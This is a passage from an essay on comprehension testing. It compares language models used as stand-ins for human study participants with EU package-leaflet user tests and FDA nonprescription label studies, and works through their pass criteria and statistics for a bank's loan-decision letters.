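Each performance study compared only three conditions, and a random ranking of three items has a correlation of at least 0.5 half the time. The models still reached 0.5 in 39 of 42 cases, compared with about 21 expected by chance, and matched the human order exactly in 18, compared with about 7. But the models are probably similar enough to make the same mistakes, so the 42 cases are not independent. The confidence intervals also don't account for uncertainty in the human ranking, although some of the differences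 between the human groups were small.

Kenny and colleagues explain how a model can rank explanations correctly even if its scores are wrong. The ranking is sure to be correct if the model's errors for two explanations differ by less than the true gap between them. Suppose 53% of a bank's loan applicants understand an explanation written as a sentence and 45% understand one shown as a chart, while a language model scores 96% and 94%. The model overestimates applicants' understanding by 43 points for the sentence and 49 for the chart. These errors differ by 6 points, which is less than the true gap of 8, so the sentence still ranks first. But the model's scores are only 2 points apart, and the bank couldn't tell from these scores that each version is unclear to about half its applicants.

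*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) used LLMs to repeat an experiment on how accurate people think news headlines are. Some models reproduced the direction of the effects, but others exaggerated or distorted their size. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* that when small changes in wording greatly changed a question's meaning, models' answers differed notably from people's. They recommend checking models against human responses for every new application.

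Models may also be too capable to stand in for ordinary readers. In a second version of the decision task, which involved classifying text, the models scored so well without help that explanations could barely improve their results. This problem will probably get worse as models improve, because a model that understands every draft of a letter can't show which draft would confuse an applicant.

Kenny and colleagues recommend using models to complement user studies rather than replace them. That seems sensible for a bank with many drafts to compare, provided it has checked the models' rankings against tests with its own applicants. The bank would still have to test applicants to find out what share of them understand the final letter.

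## Comprehension testing required for medicine information

Drug companies already have to run tests of this kind. In the European Union, a company that wants to sell a new medicine has to show regulators that people can use the leaflet in the box. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require a similar study of the label on a nonprescription medicine. Both systems require participants to give correct answers, not just call the text clear.

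### The European leaflet test

EU law requires a medicine's package leaflet to reflect "the results of consultations with target patient groups", so that it is legible, clear and easy to use. The requirement covers all medicines authorised since 30 October 2005, but the law doesn't prescribe a method. The European Commission's *Guidance concerning consultations with target patient groups for the package leaflet* (2006) accepts any method that ensures people can find the important information, understand it and act on it.

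Companies commonly use a method that began in Australia in the early 1990s. The European Commission's *Guideline on the readability of the labelling and package leaflet* (2009) describes it in an annex, as an example:

1. The company decides what the key information is, such as how to take the medicine, the warnings and the significant side effects.
2. It writes 12 to 15 questions with expected answers. The questions use different words from the leaflet, so that participants can't answer just by matching phrases.
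3. It recruits people who resemble the patients, or their carers if someone else will give the medicine. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists can't take part. The company should try to include people who find written information difficult.
4. It tries out the questions on three to six people.
5. An interviewer sees each participant alone for up to 45 minutes and asks the questions aloud, in random order. The participant finds the relevant passage in a full-colour copy of the leaflet, then explains it in their own words.
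6. The company revises the leaflet and tests it on new people until a group of ten does well enough. It then tests the final version on ten more.

Passing the test requires 90% of participants to find the information and 90% of those to show that they understand it. That is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of all participants, or 16.2 out of 20, which the Commission rounds down to 16.

To pass, a leaflet needs at least 16 of the 20 participants to find and correctly explain the relevant passage for each question. Suppose 18 participants find the passage about missing a dose, and 16 of them correctly explain what they would do. The leaflet passes on that question. If all 20 then find the passage about which painkillers to avoid, but only 15 explain it correctly, the leaflet fails, however well participants do on the other questions. This rule is stricter than the average scores that most studies of AI explanations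 report, and with good reason, since a patient who misreads one warning can come to harm despite understanding everything else.

Croatia's medicines regulator, HALMED, still refers companies to the old guideline in its *Instructions on the readability and simplicity testing of the package leaflet* (2026). A new EU directive on medicines enters into force on 23 December 2026, and most of its provisions will apply from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026). The final compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) keeps the duty to consult patients in the same words.

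### The American label study

The FDA's recommendations are in *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010), which the agency still lists as final. They aren't binding, but US rules do require nonprescription drug labels to be written so that ordinary people, "including individuals of low comprehension", are likely to understand them.

The company first picks the messages that matter most to consumers' health, such as the dose, who shouldn't take the medicine and when to stop. Before testing, it sets a target for the share of people who should understand each one, based on how serious a misunderstanding would be. Less critical messages, such as advice to keep eating healthily, don't need a target. The FDA doesn't recommend any particular figure.

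Many of the questions describe an invented situation. In one, Jennifer's son is eight years old and weighs 52 pounds, and participants have to work out from the label how many teaspoons to give him. In another, John has diabetes and wants to take the medicine, and participants say whether that is okay. They also have to explain why, which guards against lucky guesses.

The FDA also warns against offering "talk to a doctor" as a multiple-choice option, since people who don't know the answer may pick it because it sounds responsible. Sherwood's *User test*, a presentation by an assessor at Sweden's medicines agency, gives similar advice for the European test.

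Participants should be a broad sample of the people who might use the medicine, whether or not they are interested in it. The share with low literacy should match the share among US adults. Researchers should measure literacy with a short test, because education level is not a reliable guide to it. An interviewer can ask the questions aloud, so that a poor reader who understood the label doesn't lose marks for misreading a question.

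A label succeeds on a message only if the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval is above the target. If there are several critical messages, the label normally has to succeed on all of them.

These studies have no comparison group that goes without the label, so they can't measure how much the label taught people. This is a minor problem for a regulator, because a shopper who already knew about a danger is as safe as one who learned about it from the label.

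### What twenty people can establish

If 16 of 20 people answer correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%. A leaflet can therefore pass on a question that many patients would get wrong, or fail on one that most would get right:

| Share of all patients who would answer correctly | Chance that at least 16 of 20 do |
|---|---|
| 60% | 5% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 90% | 96% |

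The rule that a leaflet must pass on every question makes the test much harder to pass. If 90% of patients would answer each of 15 questions correctly, the leaflet would have a 95.7% chance of passing on any one question. If the results for different questions were independent, its chance of passing on all 15 would be 0.957¹⁵, or 52%. The real chance is probably somewhat higher, because people who do well on one question tend to do well on others.

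Repeated rounds make the test easier to pass. Suppose 70% of patients would answer a question correctly and the company's revisions don't help. The company keeps testing groups of ten until at least eight people in a group get it right, then counts that lucky group towards the final 20. The chance that the last ten bring the total to at least 16 is about 50%, compared with 24% for 20 new people. Regulators can notice this because the company has to submit the answers and every version of the leaflet it tested.

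The FDA's criterion leaves less to luck. With a target of 80%, a study of 20 people would succeed only if all 20 answered correctly, since even 19 correct answers give a lower limit of 75%. A company that expects 90% of people to understand the message, and wants a 90% chance of success, needs about

*n* = (1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 1.28 × √(0.9 × 0.1))² / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 136 participants.

If it accepts an 80% chance of success, it needs about 107.

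The European sample makes more sense as a way of finding faults, and the Commission does call user testing a development tool. If a sentence misleads 30% of readers, there is a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) that it misleads at least one person in a group of ten. *European Public Assessment Report (EPAR) summaries for the public* describes this use of testing on a summary that explains to the public how European regulators assessed a medicine. Only 6 of the summary's 19 points of information reached the target. After the researchers changed the headings, replaced difficult words and split up long sentences, 14 points reached it on paper and 16 on screen. Despite this large improvement, a leaflet with the same results would still have failed.

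### Leaflets in ordinary use

A patient at home has to think to look something up before the leaflet can help. In the test, the interviewer's question prompts them to look. The FDA acknowledges this problem and warns that comprehension results don't predict what consumers will do. It often evaluates their behavior in a separate study of people using the medicine. Buçinca and colleagues found a similar gap between test results and actual use for AI explanations, in experiments with plates of food.

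Most evidence on how well people understand leaflets outside the test is indirect. *The Challenges for EU User Testing Policies for Patient Information Leaflets* (Pelizzari, 2024) cites studies in which some people had difficulty even with well-designed leaflets. A European Patients' Forum statement on information for patients (EPF, 2025) cites a randomised survey by Mühlbauer and colleagues in which alternative leaflets improved understanding of side effects. This suggests that the usual format could be better, but a survey, like the test, prompts people with questions.

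Diapharm (2007) reported that leaflets left around 30% of patients feeling insecure, and that almost as many had at least once stopped taking a medicine, or never started, because of how a leaflet presented its information. These figures are less relevant to tested leaflets, because the article appeared less than two years after testing became compulsory and most of those patients had probably read untested ones.

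Some problems may lie in the required format. Every leaflet must follow an official template with a fixed order of headings, and Pander Maat, Lentz and Raynor (2015) pointed out that nobody had tested the template itself with users. A company whose participants get lost between sections can improve the wording but can't freely rearrange the sections. The European Medicines Agency is now revising the template, and its *QRD template revision* lists better patient input in leaflet testing among the reasons.

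Pelizzari mainly criticises the rules for testing. Companies choose the participants under vague instructions, so they may leave out people with poor literacy or from some cultural backgrounds. Companies are also allowed to run the test themselves, and Pelizzari wants independent testers instead. Both practices could plausibly bias the results, but Pelizzari analysed regulations and earlier literature rather than test results, so the article can't show how much they raise the scores.

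The criticism about translation is harder to dismiss. The Commission normally considers a test in one language sufficient and leaves the company responsible for accurate translations. A patient in Portugal may therefore rely on a leaflet that the company tested only in English, and a mistranslated warning wouldn't affect the test result.

Companies can also sometimes avoid a full test by citing results for a similar leaflet, which regulators call bridging. Sherwood is sceptical of companies that combine three or more earlier tests, because the sections still have to fit together.

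### Who chooses the participants, questions and pass mark

Both systems leave room for the choices that critics of user studies object to:

| Choice | European leaflet test | American label study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | The company recruits at least 20 people who resemble the patients, and explains its choice to the regulator | The company recruits a broad sample that includes people with low literacy, and reports whom it excluded and why |
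| Questions | The company defines the key information and expected answers beforehand, and submits the questionnaire with the results | The company sets the messages and correct answers beforehand, and can ask the FDA for advice on the plan |
| Pass mark | 16 of 20 on every question, if the company uses the Commission's example | The company sets a target for each critical message according to the medical risk |

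All of these choices require judgment as well as facts. The Commission could reasonably have required 18 correct answers out of 20, and two companies could set different targets for the same warning. The Commission forbids trivial questions meant to guarantee success, but somebody has to judge which questions are trivial. Somebody also has to judge whether a participant's own words match the expected answer. To limit this discretion, the FDA recommends that researchers record answers word for word and decide in advance how to classify them.

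Regulators publish the general rules, and companies have to commit to the details before they see the results. However, companies submit those details to the regulator and don't necessarily publish them, so an outsider who suspects that a company's questions were too easy may have to trust the regulator's judgement.

A bank could adopt most of this for its loan letters by choosing the messages that would do most harm if misunderstood, recruiting applicants who struggle with reading, and requiring a good result on every question. But the leaflet test works partly because regulators separately check the leaflet against an approved technical summary of the medicine, and must refuse authorisation if the two don't match. Participants who understand the leaflet therefore understand what regulators accept as true. There is no approved summary to check an explanation of a model's decision against,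 so the false letter in the postcode case could pass with 20 correct answers out of 20. A leaflet is also the same for every patient, whereas the bank produces a new explanation for each applicant, so it would need to test a random sample of its letters as well as a sample of its applicants. It would also need to check separately that the letters are faithful to the model.
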